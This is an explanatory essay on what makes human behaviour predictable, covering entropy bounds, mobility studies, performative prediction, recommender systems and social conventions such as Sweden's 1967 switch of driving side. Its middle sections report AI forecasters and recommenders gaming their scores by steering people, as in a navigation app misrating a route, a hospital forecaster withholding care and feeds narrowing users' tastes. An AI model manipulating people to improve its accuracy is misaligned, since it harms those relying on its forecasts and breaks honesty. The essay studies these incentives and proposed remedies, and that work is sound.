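# Legitimate and manipulative ways of making human behaviour more predictable

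## What it means for a person's behaviour to be predictable

A person's behaviour is predictable to the extent that a given observer, with given information, can forecast it. Drivers, employers and friends all act on guesses about what other people will do next. Firms and software now make enormous numbers of such forecasts, and many firms earn money when the forecasts are right. People sometimes become easier to predict because they have settled on a rule that suits everybody, and sometimes because someone has taken away their alternatives or influenced what they want.

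Suppose one person drives to work on the right-hand side of the road, like everyone else in the country, and another watches short videos in the evening. A year ago the viewer's feed mixed cookery, football, news and comedy, but now it holds almost nothing but one kind of clip, which the viewer watches. An observer could predict the side of the road or the kind of video with the same accuracy, 99 times out of 100. Most people would find the driver's regularity harmless and feel at least a little uneasy about the viewer's. Since both are equally predictable, the unease must come from how each person became predictable, what each got out of it and who can use the forecast.

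### Predictable to whom, and about what

How predictable a person's behaviour is depends on what the observer knows. A colleague who has shared an office with someone for ten years can say when that person will go to lunch, but a stranger cannot. Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that statements about predictability are "entirely conditional on information sets", meaning the facts available to the observer. They hold that nobody can determine how predictable an outcome is in itself without measuring everything relevant and modelling it perfectly, which nobody has done for social life.

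How predictable a person's behaviour seems depends on the observer's computing power as well as their knowledge, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues. A short program can produce a string of digits that is completely determined but looks random to anyone without the time to work out the rule. The way an observer keeps records also matters. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* explains that a poor choice of categories or instruments can make a process look more random than it is. For example, someone who logs which café a person visits, but not the day of the week, may think the visits are random when they follow a weekly schedule.

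Predictability also depends on how detailed the forecast is. It is easy to forecast that a commuter will be in Copenhagen tomorrow, but hard to forecast which street they will be on. Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, divided the map into squares and used phone data from 454 students in Denmark to forecast each student's next square. Accuracy for the same movements rose sharply as they enlarged the squares from 50 metres to 5 kilometres across.

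### Entropy and the best possible guess

Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a person's possible actions are. Each action carries a surprise, the base-2 logarithm of one over its probability, so that rare actions surprise more. Entropy is the average surprise:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

Suppose a driver has four routes home and is equally likely to take any of them. Each route has a surprise of 2 bits, the entropy is 2 bits, and an observer's best guess is right 25% of the time. Now suppose the probabilities are 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%. The usual route has a surprise of 0.23 bits and each of the others 4.32 bits. The entropy, which is the average surprise weighted by each route's probability, is about 0.85 bits. The best guess is now right 85% of the time, though the similarity between 0.85 bits and 85% is a coincidence. If the driver always takes the same route, the entropy is zero.

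These sums don't account for the order of a person's choices. A driver who takes the four routes in strict rotation uses each a quarter of the time, so a simple tally still gives 2 bits. But an observer who knows the rotation and yesterday's route can predict today's route with certainty. A person can therefore do many different things and still be perfectly predictable, so it helps to distinguish predictability from narrowing, which is a fall in the range of things a person does compared with what they would have done without some influence.

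Researchers can often estimate the entropy of someone's behaviour without knowing the best way to forecast it. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, lets them turn the entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, set out the steps. Call the probability of the person's most likely next action p, and the number of possible actions N. For any given p, entropy is highest when the leftover probability spreads evenly over the other N − 1 actions, and it then equals

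−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)

This quantity falls as p rises, and it cannot be less than the person's measured entropy, S. The highest possible p is therefore the value at which the formula gives exactly S. If the measured entropy is correct, no forecasting method can do better than this on average.

For the driver with probabilities of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the formula gives 85%, because the remaining 15% is split evenly among the other three routes, as the formula assumes. If the driver instead used one alternative route 15% of the time and the other two never, the entropy would drop to 0.61 bits, and the formula, with the number of routes still set to four, would give a ceiling of about 90%. The best guess would still be right 85% of the time, so the ceiling would be valid but higher than necessary. Setting the number of routes to the two in use lowers it to 85%.

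### The 93% figure and what became of it

*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) is the classic use of this method. It took three months of billing records for 50,000 mobile phone users, chosen from about 10 million, and dropped the 5,000 with the sparsest data. Each call placed the user near one phone tower, within an area of about 3 square kilometres, and the study calculated each user's entropy from the hourly sequence of towers. A typical user's location was missing for about 70% of hours, so the study had to extrapolate.

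If a typical user had moved at random among the towers they visited, their entropy would have been about 6 bits, equivalent to 64 equally likely places. Their actual entropy was 0.8 bits, equivalent to fewer than two. With 0.8 bits and 64 places, the formula above gives a ceiling of about 93%, and most users' ceilings were close to that. None fell below 80%, and people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres had ceilings about as high as those who stayed within ten. Much of the regularity lay in the order of visits, since the typical ceiling was only about 30% when calculated from how often each user visited each place alone.

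Song and colleagues made no forecasts, but they found that guessing a user's most common location for that hour of the week would be right about 70% of the time. The public learned of the study through Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010). That title presents an upper limit on how accurately location could be forecast as a fact about behaviour in general.

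Later work found that most of the 2010 study's figure reflects people staying where they are. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, studied 604 participants in a Danish phone-tracking project. They got an even higher ceiling, 95.5%, at roughly the same level of detail as the 2010 study, but guessing that a person would not move was right 88.3% of the time. The ceiling fell to 71.1% when they left out the hours in which a person did not move and considered only where that person would go next. A simple model that forecast the next place from the current one was right 39.8% of the time. Cuttone and colleagues found a similar drop, from 95% to 68%, using data from the same project.

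The ceiling can also be too high, as the driver's was. In *A Refined Limit on the Predictability of Human Mobility* (2014), Smith, Wieser and colleagues pointed out that the formula spreads the leftover probability over every place a person has visited, including places they could not reach in one step. Counting only reachable places lowered the ceiling by 11 to 24% when the researchers tracked location to within about 100 metres.

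The estimated maximum can also be too low. In *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility*, Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks on three sets of movement records and beat the supposed maximum on all of them, with accuracies of 76%, 78% and 70% against ceilings of 50%, 65% and 43%. Fano's inequality is a theorem, so the error must be in its inputs. Entropy is usually estimated by looking for repeated stretches in the record, and Kulkarni and colleagues argue that this misses patterns linking visits far apart in time. Missed patterns count as randomness, which inflates the entropy estimate and lowers the ceiling. Part of the gap may also arise because they computed each ceiling for a whole dataset but averaged the accuracies over individuals. Either way, these estimated ceilings are not true limits on prediction. Short records can produce the opposite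 error. *A refined maximum predictability for next location prediction with fusion knowledge* notes that one variant of the method rates a person who visits five places once each as 100% predictable, because each place in the record has only ever had one successor.

The most recent estimates do not use entropy. *BER-PEF* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) directly estimates the error that an ideal forecaster would make. The paper compares methods on records from New York and Tokyo in which people had logged their own visits, including versions with added noise. The older method gave figures about 44 percentage points above the best accuracy of three forecasting programs, while the paper's own best estimate came within about one point of it. A close match with the best programs so far does not prove that a better one is impossible.

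The 93% figure estimates how well an ideal forecaster could name the phone tower nearest to a frequent caller in the next hour, and there is little support for treating it as a constant of human nature. For people logging their visits on the Gowalla app, the same kind of ceiling peaks near 40%, according to *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021). The accuracy achieved in practice varies just as widely. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) reports that deep-learning models often exceed 80 to 90% on city data, while the programs in the New York and Tokyo study reached about 40%. The finding that people's movements are far more regular than chance still holds.

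### Four causes of better prediction

Suppose an observer predicts which of four routes the driver will take home, and the share of correct predictions rises from 25% to 85% over a year. The increase could have several quite different causes.

Predictions may improve because the observer has learned more about a driver who has not changed. Perhaps the route always depended on the day of the week, and the observer has only now noticed. The mobility studies show this effect alone, because their programs predicted movements that had already been recorded and that no forecast could alter. On one of the datasets that Kulkarni and colleagues used, a model based on the last two places visited was right 40% of the time, and the best neural network was right 70% of the time. When Xu, Ding and colleagues gave their program the time of each visit and the type of place, its accuracy on the same recorded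 movements rose from about 36% to 40% in New York, and from 35% to between 38% and 41% in Tokyo.

The driver's option set may have shrunk. An option set is the actions a person knows about and can take without excessive difficulty or expense. If two of the roads are closed and a third has a heavy toll, the driver takes the remaining one, even though their preferences haven't changed. Hiding the alternatives in a navigation app would have much the same effect on a driver who relies on it.

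A driver's route can also become more predictable while all the roads stay open, because the driver has come to want something else. This is called a preference shift. A change in expectations can have the same effect even if preferences stay the same. A driver who now expects a jam on three of the four routes will take the fourth, and one who expects oncoming traffic to keep to the right will keep to the right too.

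The remaining cause, a change in who is being predicted, affects only averages. If an observer predicts the choices of 50 drivers correctly 90% of the time and those of another 50 only 50% of the time, the average is 70%. If 30 of the hard-to-predict drivers then move away, the average for those who stay rises to about 79%, though none of them has changed their habits. An online service's forecasts will improve in the same way if it loses its more erratic users.

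A better model changes nothing outside the observer, whereas a smaller set of options, a change in wants or expectations, and a person's departure each change something there. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) makes a related distinction between error that comes from poor data or models and the inherent unpredictability of the system. Better data and models can remove only the first kind of error, so any further improvement requires a change in the people or their circumstances. A predictor, meaning any person, firm or AI system that forecasts someone's behaviour and gains from being right, may benefit equally from either kind of improvement, which gives some predictors a reason to change people.

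Separating the causes of predictability takes other measurements besides the hit rate. A sudden change in the hit rate is at least a reason to investigate, because large shifts in a system's predictability often accompany changes in its environment or its internal workings. Xu, Bi and colleagues give natural disasters as one example. Several causes can also act at once. The company behind the viewer's feed may have identified a taste the viewer always had, stopped offering anything else, and strengthened the taste by catering to it, while people who wanted variety closed their accounts.

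### Wanting others to be predictable, and oneself less so

People want others to be predictable because they usually have to act before they know what others will do. A pedestrian steps onto a crossing while the car is still moving, expecting the driver to stop. Parents take jobs expecting the school to open in the morning. Without some confidence of this kind, people would find it very hard to plan ahead.

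People are more guarded about being predictable themselves, partly because of rivalry. A goalkeeper who knows where the penalty is going will probably save it, and a seller who knows the most a buyer would pay can ask for exactly that. But people also vary what they do when they have no opponent. Cuttone and colleagues tracked students and found that 20 to 25% of their moves were to places the student had not been before, and that students visited about 70% of their places only once. People discover what they like by trying things out, which makes them harder to predict while they are doing it. Song and colleagues wrote that a "deep-rooted desire for change and spontaneity" persists alongside the regularity they found in people's movements, although they did not measure desires.

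The two wishes conflict less than they seem to, because a person can be predictable at one level of detail and not at another. Other drivers need to know which side of the road a car will be on, but not where it is going, which the driver can change at the next junction.

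## Why a system that predicts people gains by changing them

The usual ways of grading forecasts reward a predictor as much for making people easier to predict as for learning more about them. Whether a system acts on this incentive depends largely on how its developers train and select it.

### How grading for accuracy rewards influence

Proper scoring rules are the standard way to encourage honest forecasts. They give forecasters the best expected score for reporting what they really think, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. One such rule, the log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who was certain and right scores zero, and everyone else scores below zero.

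Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 25% chance of rain. If they report 25%, their expected score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75, or about −0.56. If they report 50%, they score about −0.69 whether or not it rains. Any figure other than 25% lowers their expected score.

A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% cannot expect a log score better than −0.69. The best expected log score for any event is the negative of its entropy (using natural logarithms instead of bits), so forecasters score better on more predictable events. This is harmless for rain, which no forecast can change. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts do not influence the outcome, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper.

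Another proper rule, the Brier score, makes it easier to see what goes wrong without that assumption. It penalises a forecaster by the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If p is the true probability and f is the forecast, the expected penalty is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can shrink the first term by learning, until f equals p. The second term depends only on the event, and it shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. A forecaster who can push p towards 0 or 1 therefore gains without learning anything.

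Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, illustrates the problem with an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. In a version with a driver and a navigation app, the driver wants to get home on time and can take either of two routes. The first gives a 50% chance of arriving on time and the second 25%. The driver takes whichever route the app rates higher, and the app's score depends only on its forecast for that route, because nobody finds out what would have happened on the other.

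| Forecasts for first and second route | Route the driver takes | True chance of arriving on time | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (honest) | First | 50% | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| 20% and 25% (first understated) | Second | 25% | −0.56 | −0.19 |

If the app makes the first route sound worse than it is, it earns a better score but halves the driver's chance of arriving on time. The driver couldn't detect the lie from their records, because it was about a road they didn't take and the forecast for the other road was accurate. Boeken and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a false warning of a terrible traffic jam sends every car onto a road where traffic is easier to predict.

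Neither score distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, so a better score conflicts with the driver's interest when the more predictable option is the worse one. If the second route had offered a 75% chance of arriving on time, the app would have earned the same −0.56 by giving honest advice, and the driver would have been better off.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can rule out this conflict if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. In the driver's case, the forecast for the chosen road was at least accurate. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules cannot guarantee even accurate forecasts if people may respond to forecasts in any way.

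In another of Hudson's examples, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without the care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast for them can be accurate, because a forecast over 70% triggers the care and lowers the risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%. The forecaster gets the best expected score by predicting exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the care, so the patients don't receive it.

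Asking for two forecasts, one with the care and one without, doesn't solve the problem. If the forecaster honestly reports a 20% risk with the care and a 90% risk without it, the hospital gives the care, and the forecaster expects a log score of about −0.50. If the forecaster instead claims that the care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it. The 90% forecast is still accurate, and the expected score improves to −0.33.

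These thought experiments illustrate a general problem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that when a forecast can influence its own outcome, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that make this difference arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence is limited, but proved that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible answers. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and proposed a class of rules that avoids this for yes-or-no questions.

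### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the others' average. These adjusted scores add up to zero, so one forecaster can gain only if another loses.

Suppose the driver consults two apps, and both falsely rate the first route at 20% and honestly rate the second at 25%. The driver takes the second route. Each app's expected score is −0.56, so the difference between their scores is zero. Neither app gains by steering the driver, because doing so makes the prediction task easier for both.

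If one app switches to the honest forecast of 50% for the first route while its rival still forecasts 20%, a driver who goes by the more favourable forecast for each route will take the first. The honest app's expected score is then −0.69 and its rival's is −0.92, so the honest app leads by 0.22. An app can also lose by overstating a route. If it rates the second route at 90%, the driver takes that route, and the other app easily outscores it by forecasting 25%.

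Hudson proves that, under this arrangement, the decision-maker takes the option they would have preferred if they had known the truth, and the forecasts for that option are honest. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

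Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. The training took account of how the models' forecasts affected the decision. Models without competition became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, because they steered the choice towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned.

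The proof assumes that all the forecasters have the same beliefs. Suppose one app is honest and well informed, and the other has no information and forecasts 50% for everything. The second app always scores −0.69, so subtracting this constant leaves the original incentive in place. If the driver averages the two forecasts, the informed app can gain 0.13 by understating its forecast for the first route as 20%, which sends the driver down the second. In *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hudson suggests using copies of the same model to get round this, but doubts that any scoring rule can guarantee honesty among forecasters with private information.

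The remedy also assumes that forecasters can only forecast. A reader of the post gave the example of a predictor that bribes the favourite in a presidential election to drop out and then bets on the other candidate. Hudson agreed that competition would not prevent this, but replied that a purely predictive model can, by default, only make predictions.

Other remedies also have drawbacks. A decision-maker can reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out, but must then define exactly what counts as a good outcome. Choosing at random among all the options and adjusting the scores to match also works, but sometimes requires taking terrible options on purpose. Boeken and colleagues propose grading only the forecaster's own error, the first term of the Brier formula, so that the forecaster gains nothing from an easier question. This requires observing at least two outcomes for each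 option taken, to estimate how unpredictable the outcomes were.

### Whether learning systems find the incentive

Developers typically train predictive models on past records, which no forecast can alter, and a navigation app does not ordinarily reason about its score. Hudson lists several ways such a model could still come to influence people for the sake of accuracy. It might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or apply patterns learned from historical data in a setting where its forecasts affect what people do. Developers or markets might also keep the systems that score best, whatever the reason for their success.

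Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied that kind of selection experimentally. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's inputs, such as its users, that the system itself causes. The change can be desirable, as when a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions alters its own data by preventing crashes, as intended. A news recommender that drives away hard-to-predict readers also changes its own data, but this effect is unintended.

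Krueger and colleagues distinguish three ideas about incentives that people often confuse. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed if the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. The system pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, a recommender may have an incentive to drive readers away but never learn to do so because its training doesn't account for who comes back.

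In their simplest test, a system predicts two numbers at every step. Both come from bell curves centred on zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. The experimenters added a loophole. If the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Using the loophole adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the first number's variance one step later, so it lowers the total expected error whenever that variance exceeds 0.25.

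Systems trained the ordinary way, by adjusting each prediction to reduce the current error, almost never used the loophole. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners in large populations often used the loophole, especially when the copying was frequent. They didn't have to look ahead to do so, because a learner that happened to predict above 0.5 had an easier task at the next step, ranked higher and was more likely to be copied.

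This also happened without selection. In a second test, an agent repeatedly chose between two actions, one of which earned half a point more immediately but reduced the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the agent to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should always have taken the immediate gain. But a standard method called Q-learning, with no copying between learners, settled on the action with the lower immediate reward in 10 of 30 runs. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so choosing this action tended to coincide with high rewards that were due to its choice in the previous round. This happened only from a particular starting point that the researchers had set up.

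*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people might use predictive AI safely. It assumes a model that makes each prediction as good as possible, without choosing early outputs to make later predictions easier. The tests by Krueger and colleagues suggest that developers can't ensure this simply by training a system to optimise for the present.

The same researchers also built a toy news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. It tried to predict which article a reader would click and put one article at the top of the page. Readers whose interests matched the top article became more likely to return, and seeing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic. The simulation therefore included changes both in which readers the system made predictions about and in what those readers preferred.

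With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training was associated with more change in the readers when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. The researchers had built the shifts into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that a change in training method can increase them. The result also depended on the mix of readers changing faster than their interests, and on starting with roughly equal numbers of each type.

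Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any change it makes. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent copying still showed it up to 20% of the time. In the news recommender, context swapping did not significantly affect the shifts under population-based training. The researchers think the method is unsuitable there because the copies develop different readerships and the best recommendations differ between them.

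### Russell's argument about recommenders

The best-known version of this worry concerns social media. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in his book *Human Compatible* that a recommender designed to maximise clicks does best by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable". He repeated the argument in his 2021 BBC Reith lectures, which the New Statesman (2021) quoted in a review.

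Suppose a viewer is equally likely to want cookery, football, news or comedy on any given evening, and clicks on the top video only if it matches. A feed that doesn't know the viewer's mood can't get a click rate above 25%. If the viewer comes to want football on 85% of evenings, the feed can get 85% by always showing football. The company earns more because the viewer's interests have narrowed.

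Getting clicks and predicting them accurately are different goals, however. A viewer who never clicked on anything would be perfectly predictable and earn the company nothing, so a feed designed for clicks gains from predictability only when it can predict that the viewer will click. It could also gain by making the viewer keener on everything, which would not narrow their tastes. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. His warnings about fascism and the possible end of the European Union depend heavily on this empirical claim.

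Russell described this as already happening. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way but questions whether existing ones do. It argues that changing people is hard, and that any gain from it may be tiny compared with the gain from matching videos to people's existing tastes. It also distinguishes changing someone's preferences from giving them new information. Someone who discovers a channel and then watches all its videos has become more predictable, but may have wanted that kind of video all along.

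A commenter on the post pointed out that Facebook had experimented with using reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error and can take later rewards into account. The incentive Russell describes is present wherever a feed earns more from users with concentrated tastes, and a training method that rewards long-run results could reveal it. But the Facebook experiment does not show that the system pursued this incentive by changing what anyone wanted.

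*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) makes the argument more precise. It argues that recommenders trained to maximise results over a long period have a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. The paper also tests a safeguard that keeps changes in users' preferences close to those the designers consider safe, such as the changes that would have happened without the recommender. Recommenders with this safeguard avoided manipulation and still produced engagement, but the users were simulated.

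In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report a field experiment with users of a short-video platform, which ran a campaign of sleep reminders to reduce late-night viewing. The campaign instead raised late-night engagement by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. In their explanation, the campaign revealed strong demand for the content it promoted, and the recommender learned from the resulting data and changed what it showed. A recommender can therefore learn from behaviour that its own platform provoked, and then reinforce it. But the platform's staff started the campaign, and the reported effects concern how much people watched, so the experiment doesn't test whether the recommender gained by making anyone more predictable.

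### Active inference and the dark room

The incentives above come from scores and payments attached to forecasts. According to active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, agents reduce prediction error even without such incentives, both by updating their beliefs and by acting to make the world fit them. Someone who expects a warm room and feels cold can conclude that the room is cold or turn up the heating. Likewise, someone who expects a flatmate home at seven can learn when the flatmate usually comes home or nag them into arriving at seven. Some researchers have used this idea to explain conformity.

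Critics of the theory object that an agent of this kind should look for a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would be surprising. It should also prefer companions who never do anything unexpected. People and animals mostly don't live like this.

Defenders reply that surprise depends on what the agent expects, and that living things have built-in expectations, or prior preferences, about being fed, warm and safe. Suppose an animal's prior preferences give being fed a probability of 90% and being hungry 10%. Being fed then carries a surprise of 0.15 bits, and being hungry 3.32 bits. In the dark room the animal will certainly be hungry, so its surprise will be 3.32 bits. If it forages, it will be fed 70% of the time, and its average surprise will be 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 3.32, or about 1.10 bits. Foraging is the better plan by this measure, even though its outcome is less certain.

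The theory also counts expected information gain in a plan's favour. In the usual formulation, an agent takes each plan's expected surprise relative to its preferences, subtracts the expected information gain, and chooses the plan with the lowest result. An animal that looks to see which of two equally likely fields contains food gains 1 bit of information. It would learn nothing by staying in the dark room, so nothing is subtracted for that plan.

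Once the theory includes prior preferences, it no longer implies that agents will try to make other people dull. A parent whose preferences include a noisy, inventive child will find silence surprising and may try to end it, while a parent with a strong preference for obedience will discourage noise and invention. But because everything depends on the preferences, an observer can explain almost any behaviour by choosing suitable ones after the fact, even that of someone who really does stay in a dark room. The word "expect" has also changed its meaning, since a starving animal may "expect" food in the theory's sense while believing that it will find none.

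Real agents probably don't minimise prediction error across everything they do. People buy detective novels and pay more for them if they can't guess the ending, and the Danish students whose phones researchers tracked kept going to new places. Machine learning systems reduce error on the particular task their developers set. An app scored on its predictions of arrival times can improve its score by changing which road a driver takes, but not by making the driver's evenings more predictable.

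## Conventions that everyone prefers to follow

Two drivers meeting on a narrow road each need to predict what the other will do, and each wants the other to predict them correctly. A convention meets both needs. It is a pattern of behaviour that each person prefers to follow as long as the others do, even though a different pattern would have worked just as well.

### The driving-side game

Suppose each driver can keep to their own left or right. They pass safely if they make the same choice and clash if they don't. In the table, a safe pass is worth 1 to each driver and a clash is worth 0, with the first driver's payoff listed first.

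| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two drivers heading towards each other each choose a side of the road at random, they clash half the time, and each driver's choice has an entropy of 1 bit. If both always keep right, or both always keep left, they never clash and the entropy is zero.

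Nobody has to enforce a convention of keeping left or keeping right, because a driver who departs from it alone reduces their own payoff from 1 to 0. Even a slight difference in expectations can start such a convention. A driver who thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will keep right has an expected payoff of 0.6 from keeping right and 0.4 from keeping left. They therefore keep right, which gives others more reason to do the same. This process changes the drivers' expectations but leaves their options and preferences the same.

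### Lewis's definition

The philosopher David Lewis turned this idea into a general theory in his 1969 book *Convention*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if the following five things are true and are common knowledge in the group:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
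3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about all the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Everyone would prefer that everyone conform to some alternative, provided that at least all but one conformed to that instead.

The first two clauses also hold for eating and sleeping, which are not conventions. The fifth excludes these by requiring an alternative that people would have followed just as willingly. The third requires people's interests to roughly coincide, which excludes a chase, where one person wants to meet and the other wants to get away. The fourth requires that drivers who keep right because others do also want any remaining driver to keep right. Lewis later loosened the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

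A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose Anna and Ben both normally keep right, and each knows the other's habit. But Anna wrongly thinks that Ben has taken her for a foreign visitor who keeps left. She expects him to move to his left to avoid her, so she moves to her left too. Ben keeps right, and they clash. Critics including Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the requirement that conventions be common knowledge. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that people needn't even know that an alternative exists. An isolated society might believe on religious grounds that its language is the only possible one, and its language would still be conventional.

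Margaret Gilbert objects that Lewis leaves out the sense that people ought to follow a convention. In her example, a social circle has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, but hardly anyone still follows it. Lewis's definition implies that the convention no longer exists, but members might still think they should send the notes. Lewis had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that conventions tend to become norms because someone who breaks one acts against both their own preferences and other people's, and others will tend to reproach or distrust them.

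Gilbert replied that a tendency isn't enough, since people could follow a convention in Lewis's sense without ever thinking that they owed it to each other. In her account, the parties jointly accept a rule as a group and are answerable to one another for keeping it. In 2008 she conceded that Lewis's account may fit some social phenomena well. Driving seems to be one of them, because the wish to avoid a crash is enough to explain why people keep to the same side.

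### How a convention can start without agreement

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people to choose a time and place to meet a friend in New York City on a given day, without communicating. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Schelling called an option that stands out from the others a focal point. The philosopher David Lewis held that people first arrive at a convention by chance, by agreement or because one option stands out, and that each success makes that option stand out more the next time.

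Gilbert objected that an option's conspicuousness gives people no reason to choose it unless they can assume that others will choose it too. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies conventions with evolutionary models, argues that chance, rather than conspicuousness, can determine which option becomes the convention. If 60% of drivers happen to keep right, they pass oncoming drivers safely more often than those who keep left. If the more successful habit spreads, keeping right will take over.

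The economist Robert Sugden replies that learning from experience also depends on people noticing the same patterns. Ten cars that kept right on a weekday are evidence for "keep right", but also for "keep right on weekdays". Drivers who draw different lessons could collide on Sunday, so they need a shared sense of which pattern to continue.

### Sweden changes sides

Sweden drove on the left until 3 September 1967, although its neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. Drivers therefore sat next to the kerb and had a poor view of the road ahead when overtaking. In a 1955 referendum, 82.9% voted to stay on the left and 15.5% to change, according to MDWiki's *1955 Swedish driving side referendum*. Turnout was 53%, so opponents of the change made up about 44% of registered voters. Parliament nevertheless approved the change in 1963 by almost six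 to one. The Council of Europe and the Scandinavian Council had urged the change, and officials expected cross-border traffic to grow at least tenfold between 1955 and 1970.

Drivers could not have switched from left to right one at a time. Suppose two drivers who meet get 2 each if both keep right, 1 each if both keep left, and 0 if they keep to different sides. Everyone would be better off on the right, but a driver who switched alone would get 0. A driver who believes that a share q of the others will keep right can expect 2q from switching and 1 − q from staying, so switching is better only if q is over a third. The government could raise everyone's q at the same time by announcing a date for the switch.

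Baldwin, an American highway official who visited Stockholm around the time of the change, described the preparations in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*. Workers put up or replaced about 220,000 signs and painted white road markings for the new system while drivers were still obeying the old yellow ones. The planners decided against letting people practise, because drivers in a simulation who switched from left to right and back made more mistakes than those who stayed on the left. Every household received a 32-page pamphlet, and a song called "Keep to the right, Svensson" reached number five in the charts, according to Popular Science. At 4:50 on the Sunday morning, the few drivers on the road stopped, moved to the right-hand side and waited ten minutes before driving on. Nearly 150,000 volunteers helped pedestrians at crossings in the first days, and speed limits were lower.

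Sweden reported 157 accidents that day, far fewer than usual. Over the first two months, fatal accidents were well below the seasonal average and total accidents were about average, although injuries involving bicycles and mopeds rose at first. The country had 1,077 road deaths in 1967, 18% fewer than the 1,313 that Popular Science gives for 1965 and Viewpoint Vancouver (2018) gives for 1966.

These figures can't show how much the change of side itself helped. Swedes drove on the left for the first eight months of 1967, and casualties were already falling. A motion in the Swedish parliament (Riksdag, 1968) put the number of people killed or injured at 24,931 in 1965, 22,743 in 1966 and between 21,000 and 21,500 in 1967. The number therefore fell more in 1966 than in 1967. The motion attributed most of the 1967 drop to stricter policing and the information campaign. Total deaths gradually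 rose again in later years, but deaths per car kept falling.

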